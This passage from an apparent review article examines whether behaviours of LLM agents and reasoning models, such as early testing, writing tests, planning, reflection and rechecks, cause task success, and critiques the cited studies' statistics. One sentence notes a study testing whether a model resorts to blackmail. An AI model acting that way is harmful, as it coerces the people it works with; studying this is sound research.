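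This matters in Li and Gonzalez's own example, which compares a successful and a failed run on a bug in the software package sepal_ui. In both runs, the agent thinks, looks at the project folder and reads its introduction. In the successful run, it then locates the tests, confirms that the test tool works and runs a failing test, while in the failed run it reads the test file without running it and searches the code three times. Li and Gonzalez place the split at the fifth or sixth step, but the runs already differed at the fourth, when the agent opened the file listing the package's dependencies in the successful run and began exploring the code in the failed one. The agent therefore had different information in the two runs before it ran a test in either.

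Early testing may therefore result from something that had already gone well. An agent that happens to find the right test command can run more tests, and it also has a working setup for the rest of the task. An agent whose first guess about the bug's location is correct needs fewer searches, so tests make up a larger share of its commands. Edits to many files may likewise result from a wrong diagnosis, which restricting the agent to one file would not correct.

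Whether the agent's first guess is right can explain the whole observed link between early testing and success. Suppose an agent runs one task 200 times and early testing has no effect on success. In 100 runs it first guesses the right file, and it succeeds in 75 of these and tests early in 60. In the other 100 it succeeds in 45 and tests early in 40. Within each group, the success rate is the same with and without early testing. Across all 200 runs, however, the agent succeeds in 63 of the 100 runs with early testing and 57 of the 100 without it, because it tests early more often when its first guess is right.

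| | Tested early | Did not test early |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 63 | 57 |
| Failures | 37 | 43 |

The run that tested early is the successful one in 63 × 43 = 2,709 pairs and the failed one in 57 × 37 = 2,109. Early testing therefore scores 56%, the same as in the CoderForge runs, even though the agent and the task are fixed and testing has no effect on the outcome.

Lucky guesses do affect real agents. Some of the desktop tasks used by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had instructions that could reasonably be read in more than one way. When they rewrote the instructions to make the success criteria explicit, the GPT-5 agent's success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. The agent had presumably failed some of the original tasks because it chose an interpretation the grader did not accept, and its later habits might not have revealed the mistake.

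Lee (2026) argues in *Capable but Unreliable* that same-agent pairs can nevertheless support a causal conclusion. Lee analysed 22 models with three attempts each at 108 tasks involving tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and databases. In 515 combinations of model and task, some attempts succeeded and others failed. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by related models. The overlap between the tools an agent used and this list, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.06 higher in its successes than in its failures.

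Lee treats this difference as the effect of staying close to the usual solution, assuming that the randomness in a run is unrelated to whether the run would succeed. The random draws may well meet that condition. But they determine every choice in the run, including the agent's diagnosis, searches, edits and tools, so random variation between runs does not change one behaviour while holding the others fixed.

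Lee's best reply is the timing of the gap in overlap, which was indistinguishable from zero halfway through the runs and appeared only by the 75% point. An early split in tool choice therefore cannot explain it. But a wrong assumption can go unnoticed for a long time before it changes which tools the agent uses. A run that stalls will also miss the tools that successful agents use in their final steps, so the failure itself lowers its overlap. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) locates the points where failed and successful coding runs separate but leaves the causes to future intervention studies. Replaying runs from a shared point would remove differences that arose before that point.

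### Looking for links that stay stable

Another approach is to look for behaviours whose link with success holds in different settings. *ReBeCA* (Yan, Shang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that repeatedly criticise and revise their own answers. It builds on invariant causal prediction, a statistical method introduced in 2016. The idea is that if a set of variables includes all the direct causes of an outcome, its relationship with the outcome should stay the same when other conditions change.

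For example, if feedback that identifies a calculation error helps a model reach the right answer, the link between the two should hold in both algebra and geometry. If long feedback goes with success only because easy algebra problems happen to get longer feedback, that link should weaken or disappear in geometry. The method works only if the settings differ in ways that would disrupt a link that isn't causal.

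Yan and colleagues used four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 100 mathematics problems and 100 translations. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers, writes feedback and revises, for five rounds. At each step, the system samples 20 versions, groups them by meaning and keeps a typical one from the largest group.
2. A language model labels whether each round tried to improve a particular quality. For mathematics, these are completeness, specificity, depth of analysis, and clarity and organisation.
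3. A search algorithm proposes networks of causes that fit the data, under the rule that a later round cannot affect an earlier one. Different parts of the data and different scoring rules produce several candidate sets of direct causes.
4. The researchers keep the set that best predicts outcomes in data left out of the search. They check that it does better than using no behaviours or all of them.
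5. They divide the data into 20 parts and check that each chosen behaviour has a similar link with the outcome throughout.

For mathematics, the procedure selected attention to clarity and organisation in the second round and to specificity in the fourth. The chance of a correct final answer was about 30 percentage points higher with attention to clarity and organisation, and 16 points higher with attention to specificity. For translation, it selected clarity and organisation in the third round, but translations with that kind of feedback were 53 to 55 points less likely to improve.

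Stability is weaker evidence here than the theory requires, because the 20 parts are random divisions of the same data. Each part contains a similar mix of problems and models, so a false link will look about as stable as a real one. The data also combine all four models but leave out model size as a possible cause. If larger models organise their feedback better and solve more problems, clarity will predict success in every part even if it doesn't cause it. The search algorithm assumes that no such hidden common cause exists.

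The quality of the first answer could be another hidden cause, and it would explain why the sign changes between mathematics and translation. A model whose mathematical answer is already right has little to criticise except its presentation. Success in mathematics means the final answer is correct, so feedback on clarity would correlate with success. Success in translation means the final version is better than the first. A good first translation would also attract comments on clarity, but it would leave less room for improvement.

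The labels may also depend on the outcome, because the judge saw the reference answer. The written definitions of the four mathematical qualities are almost identical. Each one, including the definition of clarity, covers whether the feedback checks for unsolved parts and missing information.

Yan and colleagues then tested the two mathematical behaviours by intervention. On 50 harder competition problems, they told the models to emphasise clarity in the second round, specificity in the fourth, or both. The table shows the number of correct final answers.

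| Instruction | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | Total of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 | 19 | 21 | 53 |
| Clarity in round 2 | 1 | 14 | 26 | 23 | 64 |
| Specificity in round 4 | 1 | 10 | 32 | 21 | 64 |
| Both | 0 | 9 | 19 | 23 | 51 |

Each instruction alone added 11 correct answers, or 5.5 percentage points, and the two together added none. Yan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.013, but only for a difference somewhere among the four conditions. The whole gain from specificity came from the 4B model, which solved 13 more problems. The 1.7B model solved two fewer, and the other models' totals did not change.

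This is better evidence of an effect than the stability analysis, because the researchers deliberately changed the instructions. But it does not confirm that the analysis had found the right behaviours, because no condition asked for a quality that the procedure had rejected, such as completeness in the third round. An arbitrary extra instruction might have helped the 4B model just as much.

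## What happens when agents are told to test, plan or use tools more or less

Researchers often build a behaviour into a scaffold because it correlates with success. For example, *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) reports that coding agents resolved 69.84% of issues when they reasoned about how the program would behave and 50.81% when they did not. The researchers then built DeskCheck, a scaffold that requires this reasoning at every phase. But the 19-point gap was calculated by pooling 14 sets of runs by different agents, so part of it may come from stronger agents reasoning this way more often.

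A more direct test is to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the instruction. The difference in success is the effect of the instruction, whatever the agent does in response. To estimate the effect of the behaviour, researchers also need to know how much the instruction changed that behaviour and whether it changed anything else.

### Asking agents to write more or fewer tests

Chen, Peng and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for test writing in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. They used SWE-bench Verified and mini-SWE-agent, a small scaffold that gives the model one command-line tool and one sentence of advice about testing edge cases. The model otherwise decides whether and how to test.

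They first examined public runs by six models on the 500 tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The top-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote one in 83.6% and solved 74.4%. The models differ in too many other ways for these figures to show what the tests contributed.

Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt for four of the models. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one runnable test file. For Kimi and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, they deleted the prompt's advice about edge cases and told the models not to write any new test files or scripts. They paired each of the 2,000 new runs with the same model's public run on the same task.

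| Model | Instruction | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks that changed as intended | Change in tasks solved, out of 500 | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 2.4% to 95.6% | 93.2% | 0 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 62.0% to 97.8% | 36.8% | −5 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 97.6% to 30.2% | 68.0% | −13 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
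| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 88.4% to 14.6% | 74.6% | −9 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

These instructions changed test writing a great deal, whereas Wiedmann and colleagues' verification prompts had hardly changed what agents did. Gemini's figure is only 36.8% because it already wrote tests for most tasks. Of the 190 tasks for which it had written none, it wrote one for 184 under the new prompt.

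Token use changed much more than the number of tasks solved. GPT-5.2 read 9.0% more tokens and wrote 19.8% more, but solved the same number of tasks. Kimi read 49.0% fewer tokens and wrote 43.1% fewer, while DeepSeek read 32.9% fewer and wrote 14.0% fewer. Gemini's token use did not change significantly.

DeepSeek's results also show how misleading the original correlation was. In its public runs, DeepSeek solved 63% of the tasks for which it wrote a test file (277 of 442) and 40% of the others (23 of 58). If the test files had caused that 23-point gap, DeepSeek would have solved about 86 fewer of the 373 tasks where it stopped writing them, but it solved 21 fewer.

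Even some of that loss is probably due to chance. DeepSeek originally wrote no test file for 58 of the tasks and solved 23 of them. The second time, it solved 33 of those 58, although it wrote a test file for only four. A run that goes wrong early may end with neither a test nor a solution, and a second attempt will often go better. Most of the 23-point gap therefore seems to reflect how the original runs happened to go.

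### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

None of the four changes in tasks solved is statistically significant, so chance could explain each one. But the confidence intervals include effects large enough to matter in practice. Kimi's interval extends from a loss of 32 tasks in 500 to a gain of 6. With this many tasks and this much variation between runs, a real loss of 3 percentage points would be significant only about a third of the time.

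DeepSeek, like Kimi, solved fewer tasks. Together the two models solved 22 fewer in 1,000 attempts, with an interval of roughly −5.0 to +0.6 points if the attempts are treated as independent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons "do not establish equivalent effectiveness". To establish that, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, perhaps 2 points either way, and then show that the whole interval lies within that range, which none of the four intervals does.

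GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks after being told to write tests, but not all the same ones. It solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Writing tests might help on some tasks and hurt on others, or the outcomes might vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt only once per task, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

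Repeated runs of a similar model suggest that ordinary variation is enough to explain the 11% of tasks on which GPT-5.2's outcome changed. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, ran GPT-5 mini three times with an unchanged prompt on 497 of the same tasks, using a different scaffold from the GPT-5.2 runs. The outcome was the same all three times on 401 tasks. On each of the other 96, one run differed from the other two, so any two runs disagreed on about 13% of the tasks on average.

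### Correcting for agents that ignored the instruction

Kimi's average loss of 2.6 points includes tasks on which it went on writing tests. Suppose the new prompt can affect the outcome only by stopping Kimi from writing a test file. The prompt then has no effect on tasks where Kimi's test writing did not change, and the whole loss comes from the 68% where it stopped:

−2.6 / 0.68 ≈ −3.8 points

This is an instrumental-variable estimate, with the instruction as the "instrument" that shifts the behaviour. Unlike the original figure, it estimates how much test files affect success on the tasks where the instruction stopped Kimi from writing them. The uncertainty grows by the same factor, so the interval becomes −9.4 to +1.8 points. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives about −2.4 points.

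The assumption behind the division probably fails here. The new prompt banned scripts as well as test files and removed the reminder about edge cases, so Kimi may have thought less about unusual inputs. Kimi also made 35.4% fewer model calls per task. The −3.8 figure could overstate the value of the test files, because shorter runs may contain less reading and fewer revisions, or understate it, because they may leave the model with less text to keep track of. Some of the public runs also used different versions of the scaffold or a different provider, so Chen and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the prompt alone.

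The agents could still check their work by running the project's existing tests or by trying out the code from the command line without creating a file, neither of which would count as writing a test. Many of the test files were also partly for looking at values. On solved tasks with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that print a value and five that check a condition. An agent that cannot create a file can print the same values from the command line. The experiment therefore estimates what test files add when other checks remain available, which is probably less than the value of checking as a whole.

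Telling an agent to write a test also does not ensure that the test is good. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared 179,732 test files by agents with 24,941 by people. The agents' tests covered a wider variety of edge cases but contained more code patterns that can make a test pass or fail unpredictably, at 0.41 per file compared with 0.30 in people's tests.

### Taking the tool away

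Removing a tool ensures that an agent doesn't use it, whereas the agent could ignore advice not to use it. Removal also prevents uses that have nothing to do with checking.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, restricted code execution in steps. They tested three coding agents on 200 SWE-bench tasks: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent attempted every task under five conditions, for a total of 3,000 runs:

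- it could run code freely;
- it could run code freely, but the prompt asked it to consider the cost;
- it had a budget of three test runs;
- it had a budget of one test run;
- the prompt told it not to run tests, and the researchers did not install the software that the project needed.

The last condition both discouraged agents from testing and removed their ability to run tests. Agents sometimes tried anyway, but the attempts failed and gave no useful feedback. They could still use a basic Python interpreter for simple calculations.

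Claude Code solved 63% of tasks when the prompt banned execution and 64% when execution was allowed. For Claude Code and Codex together, the gap was 1.25 points, or about five tasks in 400. OpenCode solved 10% either way. The result also held when the researchers enforced the ban through the tools instead of the prompt. Without execution, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about half the time.

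The 1.25-point gap is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way if paired outcomes vary as much as GPT-5 mini's did between repeated runs. A large average benefit from execution is therefore unlikely on these tasks, but a modest one is possible.

If checks help by providing information, preventing agents from running code should reduce task success unless the results would rarely have led to a successful repair. Lin and colleagues found signs that they rarely would have. Claude Code and Codex finished 54% to 66% of cases in a single edit, and 81% to 100% of their failures had passed the agent's own tests, which therefore gave it no reason to revise a wrong patch. Only 11% of OpenCode's failures passed its own tests, so when it failed, it usually had evidence that its patch was wrong but could not repair it. It did best with a budget of one test run.

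These results need not conflict with the 25-point gain that Luo and colleagues measured from the first complete solution, because agents that cannot run tests may write better first versions.

The tasks differ as well, and models may remember fixes from the well-known Python projects in SWE-bench. Lin and colleagues included Qwen2.5-Coder because its training data ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified, but that data could still contain the fixes, which were already public. Execution may matter more on unfamiliar code.

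Researchers can also force agents to use a tool by removing the alternatives. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes a condition in which the agent has to do all its work, including reading and editing files, by executing code. The restriction changes how the agent does every part of the task, so it cannot isolate the value of running tests.

### Adding, removing and reordering steps in a plan

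SWE-agent's prompt tells the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, edit the code and validate the change. Liu and colleagues tested four models with eight versions of this plan, on 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Including two repeats of the standard plan, they did 21,120 runs. The main effects on SWE-bench Verified were as follows.

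| Change to the standard plan | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| No plan at all | Lower for all four models: slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, sharply for DeepSeek-R1 |
| No reproduction step | Lower for all four |
| No validation step | Much lower for GPT-5 mini, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Run existing tests at the start and end | Little change for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
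| Edit before reproducing the bug | Moderately lower for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, almost unchanged for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Repeat the plan every five steps | Higher for all four |

Plans clearly affect success in this scaffold, but their effects are harder to trace to particular steps. Without a plan, Devstral-small still followed most of the standard steps, presumably because of its training, while the two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from finding the code to editing it. Leaving a step out of a plan can also act as an instruction to skip it. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently with a plan that omitted only bug reproduction than with no plan.

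The DeepSeek-R1 results show most clearly that a prompt's effect may not come from the behaviour it mentions. When the researchers removed the reproduction step from its plan, the model wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 cases, which led to repeated errors and ended the runs. Its success rate fell mainly because it could no longer operate the scaffold. Dividing that drop by the change in reproduction tests, as in the correction for Kimi, would credit the tests with an effect they did not have.

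Reminding agents of the plan every five steps improved success for all four models, but Liu and colleagues found that only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely as a result. They suggest that reminders stop agents from drifting into irrelevant work. The benefit for the other three models may therefore come from renewed attention to the task, and a reminder of the original request might have worked as well.

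The experiments also show why correlations between plan-following and success are poor evidence of whether following the plan helps. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan more closely in their successful runs. GPT-5 mini followed it slightly more closely in its failures, though the difference was not significant. It often skipped reproduction on easy tasks and followed the plan more fully on hard ones. Removing the validation step badly hurt GPT-5 mini's performance, even though the correlation would suggest that the plan was useless or harmful to it.

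A step can also do harm if the agent performs it poorly. Without a plan, GPT-5 mini solved 34 tasks that it had failed with the standard plan, but it had failed only four of them in all three standard runs. In the cases the researchers inspected across the models, the standard plan had led the agent to write a wrong reproduction test, and it then kept changing its patch without success. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Some of these cases may still be luck, because an agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail three times in a row about half the time.

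A prompt experiment measures the effect of one wording on one model in one scaffold. Evidence about the behaviour itself would be stronger if several differently worded prompts changed the behaviour by different amounts and success changed in proportion. Researchers would also need to check that run length, tool errors and other habits did not explain the pattern.

### Planning on a schedule and replanning after a failure

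In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often an agent plans. They reason that a new plan is worthwhile only if the expected improvement over keeping the old one outweighs the extra tokens, the delay and the instability, meaning the harm from changing course too often.

The test used Llama-3.3-70B in Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures. The model played 100 games at each of several planning frequencies, including these three.

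| Planning frequency | Share of maximum reward | Tokens written per game |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps gave the best result, but it used about 20 times as many tokens as never planning, for a gain equivalent to less than one of the game's 22 achievements. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps and lost most of that gain.

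In a second game, the agent had to find its way through a network of points while seeing only those nearby. Agents that planned at every step were the most likely to return to the point they had just left, which is consistent with instability. Agents that never planned also went back often.

How often it was best to plan depended on the model. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B's performance in Crafter fell sharply as it planned more, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network game with little or no planning. The instruction to plan also had side effects here, as Gemini did worse in Crafter partly because it mixed up the marker for a plan with the markers for its own reasoning. Paglieri and colleagues also tried telling models to plan only when necessary, but the models often planned at every step or not at all.

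The third view predicts that replanning after a failure helps more than planning on a schedule, because the agent has learned that its old plan does not work, whereas scheduled planning happens whether or not anything has changed. Experiments with robots support this, though some were designed in a way that made any other result unlikely. In *AEROS* (2026), one alignment step failed 30% of the time in 100 simulated trials. A robot with a fixed plan succeeded in 70% of the trials, and one that replanned after every step succeeded in all of them. The fixed plan had no way to respond to the failed step, so its success rate largely reflects the failure rate that the researchers chose.

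*DynaHarness* (2026) provides a fairer comparison, because the robot with the fixed plan could retry failed steps and rerun the plan. Across 800 paired episodes using the same model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the full system succeeded in 74.00% and the fixed-plan version in 63.75%. Second attempts alone cannot explain the 10-point gap, since both versions could make them. But the full system could also substitute one skill for another and insert recovery steps, so the gap reflects the combined effect of these abilities. The researchers ran the comparison on development tasks, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

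Evidence from web agents is weaker because it lacks a control for extra attempts. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested three models on 104 tasks on live websites. An agent that repeatedly failed at part of a task could revise its plan once using what it had learned. This substantially improved task success, but some of the gain might have come from simply trying again.

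The revised plans resembled human plans less than the originals did. For plans written in ordinary language, the share of human steps with a direct counterpart in the agent's plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. The agents may have adapted to the website, or left out steps they had already completed. In either case, similarity to a human plan was a poor measure of whether replanning helped.

### Correcting coding agents during a run

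A scaffold can also give instructions only when an agent seems to be in trouble. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on coding agents used by engineers at Meta. Every few steps, a separate language model checks the transcript for three kinds of problem: departures from the user's request, reasoning problems such as endless loops, and repeated tool failures. If it finds one, the system inserts advice into the agent's conversation, for example to stop rereading an unchanged file. In an earlier sample, about 29% of runs had at least one of these problems.

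Agents recovered in 90.93% of the 5,194 runs that received one intervention and in 79.07% of the 5,360 runs that received several. A language model judged recovery from the 15 steps after the advice, counting an agent as recovered if the particular problem had stopped and the agent was making clear progress. An agent can meet this standard and still produce the wrong code.

The recovery rate also does not show how many agents would have recovered without help, because all these runs received the advice. Nanda and colleagues note that some agents had already recovered by the time late advice arrived. Grouping runs by the number of interventions further favours those with only one, since a run with lasting problems is likely to trigger a second. A manual check of a few dozen runs also found that about one in seven of those the judge had labelled as recovered had not recovered.

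In a separate experiment, researchers ran the detector on a random part of live traffic without giving advice and compared the results with traffic where the system intervened. The detector found a problem in 18.61% of its checks without advice and 15.14% with it. The reported p-value of about 0.00003 treats the 8,032 checks as independent, although they come from only 1,470 runs. If the checks within each run always agreed, the difference would not be significant at the 5% level. The true strength of the evidence is somewhere between these extremes.

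The largest comparison was a 15-day trial that split live traffic equally between a group with the system switched on and a control group without it.

| Outcome | Change with the system on | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tool calls | −4.2% | 0.0096 |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Interventions by engineers per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Agent running time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

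These are relative changes. For example, the share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Unlike the recovery rates, these figures come from a comparison with similar sessions that received no advice, so they are much better evidence that the system had an effect. The changes are also far smaller than a 90% recovery rate might suggest, partly because the averages include many sessions in which the agent needed no correction.

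None of the four outcomes measures task success. Engineers may intervene less because the agents did better work, but also because they gave up on a session or overlooked a mistake. The measure could also hide a benefit, because the advice sometimes led an agent to stop and ask the user. Comparing how often engineers in the two groups kept the agent's code would come closer to measuring success.

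## Whether longer reasoning and reflection improve answers

Agents write reasoning before and between their actions, and models that write more of it often score higher. The extra reasoning could lead the model to a better first answer, or it could help through reflection, where the model corrects mistakes after reaching that answer. Researchers have separated these two effects mainly on mathematics problems, because a program can grade every answer the model considers along the way.

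### Before and after the first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured both parts in eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The study collected 3,427 solutions from each model on five benchmarks. The easiest was MATH-500, where the best models score above 95%, and the hardest were the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, from an American competition for strong school students.

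A language model read each solution and marked every line that gave an answer to the question, right or wrong. A program then graded the marked answers. People checked 426 of the marks and agreed with 94% of them. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first marked answer as reflection, and each stretch from one answer to the next as a separate reflection.

Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning a right answer stayed right or a wrong answer stayed the same. Corrective reflections, which turned a wrong answer into a right one, usually made up less than 2%. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

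The 90% figure understates how useful reflection is, because reflection cannot correct an answer that is already right. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, most of its reflections will confirm right answers, however good it is at finding errors. The share of errors that reflection removes is more informative. We can estimate this share for Qwen3-8B because Kang and colleagues also trained a small detector to end the model's reasoning at its first answer.

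| Benchmark | Accuracy with reflection | Accuracy when stopped at the first answer | Tokens saved by stopping | Share of errors that reflection removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 28.7% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 23.2% | 17% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 36.5% | 30% |
| MATH-500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 49.4% | 54% |
| Olympiad Bench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 28.4% | 14% |
| Average | 84.7% | 80.9% | 29.9% | 20% |

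On MATH-500, a gain of only 3 points removed more than half of the remaining errors. The detector may account for some of the difference, since stopping the model at a line that was not yet an answer would also lower accuracy. But the comparison uses the same model and problems, so it is good evidence that reflection raises accuracy by a few points on these benchmarks. Kang and colleagues reduced the average loss to 2.9 points by letting the model continue to its third answer on problems that a second classifier flagged as likely to need correction. This version saved 24.5% of the tokens.

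### How reflection can go with accuracy without correcting errors

Models trained on long solutions full of reflection do better, which is puzzling if reflection corrects so little. Kang and colleagues investigated by training models on examples with different amounts of it:

1. They took solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B, and kept those that ended correctly and reached the right answer more than six times.
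2. They made six versions of each solution, cut after the first, second and so on up to the sixth candidate answer.
3. They added a marker that ends the reasoning and let the original model write the final answer, so that no example broke off abruptly.
4. They removed examples until each of the six training sets had 28 million tokens. The set with the shortest examples then covered 6,754 problems, and the set with the longest covered 3,405.

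The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set. With Qwen3-8B's solutions, training on the longest examples led to accuracy that was 4.05 points higher on average than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later correction for 0.3. The models trained on the longest examples also wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem, while their reasoning before the first answer stayed about the same length.

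Of the two groups of models, one reflects far more and scores 4 points higher, but most of the gap would remain if every model stopped at its first answer. The training is a confounder because it produced both the better first answers and the longer reflection. Someone comparing transcripts might therefore mistakenly credit the reflection for the gap.

Kang and colleagues suggest that examples with more reflection help on new problems because they show several ways to solve the same problem. The experiment does not separate this explanation from the effect of more text, since the longest examples contain about twice as much text per problem as the shortest.

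RL had a similar effect in two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after training.

| Training | Points gained from better first answers | Points gained from reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with six candidate answers instead of one | 3.75 | 0.3 |
| RL, 7-billion-parameter model | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| RL, 32-billion-parameter model | 4.6 | 0.3 |

Training on more examples of successful correction did not make models better at correcting themselves. Kang and colleagues found about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a solution with a correction and one with only confirmations. They varied the share of corrective solutions in the training set from none to all. The chance that a wrong candidate answer led directly to a right one did not rise consistently with that share, staying between 3.6% and 5.9%, and each model's accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points. Weatherhead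 and colleagues found that when models wrote trick questions, those marketed for their reasoning gained no more from reflection than the others.

Task difficulty can also create a correlation between reflection and accuracy. Kang and colleagues' models produced more candidate answers on easier benchmarks, so a count across problems would associate reflection with success even if reflection had no effect. *ReflCtrl* counted reflective remarks anywhere in the reasoning and found more of them on hard questions, which would bias the correlation in the opposite direction. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the models, the problems and the definition of reflection.

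### Suppressing rechecks

Models also check intermediate results before they reach an answer. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, used GPT-5 to find reflective steps throughout the reasoning and sort them into rethinks, which change the strategy, and rechecks, which verify a result the model has already derived. Reflective steps often made up about a third or more of the reasoning. In Qwen3-8B's solutions, 40% to 58% of reflective steps were rechecks, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks found no error.

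Long and colleagues then suppressed rechecks while models were working. A small classifier predicts whether each new sentence starts a recheck, with 97% accuracy in tests. When it predicts a recheck, the system inserts a sentence telling the model that the result needs no further checking and that it should go on to the next step. If the wording is weaker, the model may start another check.

The system can do this for every recheck or only for some. The selective version finds the 30 most similar rechecks in a store of 10,000 from the same model's earlier work, and intervenes only if more than 80% of those 30 found no error. The changes below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

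| Model | Accuracy, all rechecks suppressed | Accuracy, selective | Length, all rechecks suppressed | Length, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.39 points | +0.48 points | −11.4% | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.45 points | −0.88 points | −11.0% | −7.75% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.70 points | +0.57 points | −12.7% | −8.9% |

Suppressing every recheck lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Rechecks therefore seem to help, even though most of them find no errors. But part of the loss may come from the sentence inserted to suppress rechecks, which also states that the model's result is fine, even when it is wrong.

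The evidence that selective suppression improves accuracy is weak. Selective suppression raised accuracy in six of the 15 combinations, lowered it in eight and left it unchanged in one. The published averages also differ from plain averages of the five benchmark results. For QwQ-32B, the published gain is 0.57 points, but the plain average gives 0.08. Long and colleagues report savings of up to 20.3% of tokens, but their detailed results show that this saving came from full suppression and that selective suppression saved at most 16.8%.

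How often rechecks are useful is also uncertain. About 30% of the rechecks in the store found an error, compared with 5% to 15% in the earlier analysis. The rechecks in the store came from different problems, and Long and colleagues left out cases GPT-5 could not classify.

### Which sentences change the answer

Suppression measures the joint effect of many checks. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead measured the effect of single sentences by restarting a model's reasoning at each one. They used one 14-billion-parameter model and ten hard mathematics questions that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each question, they used one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences each.

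They generated 100 continuations that kept a given sentence and 100 in which the model wrote a new one in its place. They ignored replacements that meant much the same as the original. The sentence's importance is the difference between the final answers in the two groups:

importance = D_KL[ p(answer without the sentence) ‖ p(answer with the sentence) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. If there are only two possible answers, and 70% of continuations are right with the sentence and 40% without it, the sentence's importance is 0.19. If the sentence instead lowers the figure from 70% to 40%, its importance is 0.18. High importance therefore means that a sentence affects the answer, but the effect may be to make a wrong answer more likely.

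Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that went back on an earlier step, had more effect than calculations or recalled facts. When Bogdan and colleagues instead used an older method, making the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations changed the answer most. Both results can be right, because a calculation supplies the answer, but a model that has chosen a plan will usually do the calculation anyway.

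One of their questions asks how many binary digits (bits) the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first works towards 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three bits. A sentence proposing a different method could change the model's answer, but the arithmetic after that sentence would be much the same in most continuations.

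These findings are compatible with the high share of confirmatory reflections. Bogdan and colleagues chose questions whose outcome was uncertain and excluded everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Most confirmatory reflection probably comes after that point.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that after a sentence was deleted, models often wrote the same idea again later, so the study resampled until the idea no longer appeared before comparing outcomes. It also found that handwritten insertions changed a model's decisions less than sentences of similar meaning that the model generated itself. In a test of whether a model resorts to blackmail, 24.5% of handwritten insertions had no effect on the surrounding reasoning, compared with 11.4% of the model's own sentences. Long and colleagues' suppression sentence was also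 handwritten, so their experiment may understate what models lose without rechecks.

Another approach is to alter a reasoning step and see whether the answer changes. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes adding small random amounts to the numbers in a step, and calls steps with little effect on the answer "decorative". The method tests each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers altered too. The second test matters for steps that check earlier work, because a step that repeats a calculation may appear to have no effect while the original calculation is intact.

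### Changing approach partway through

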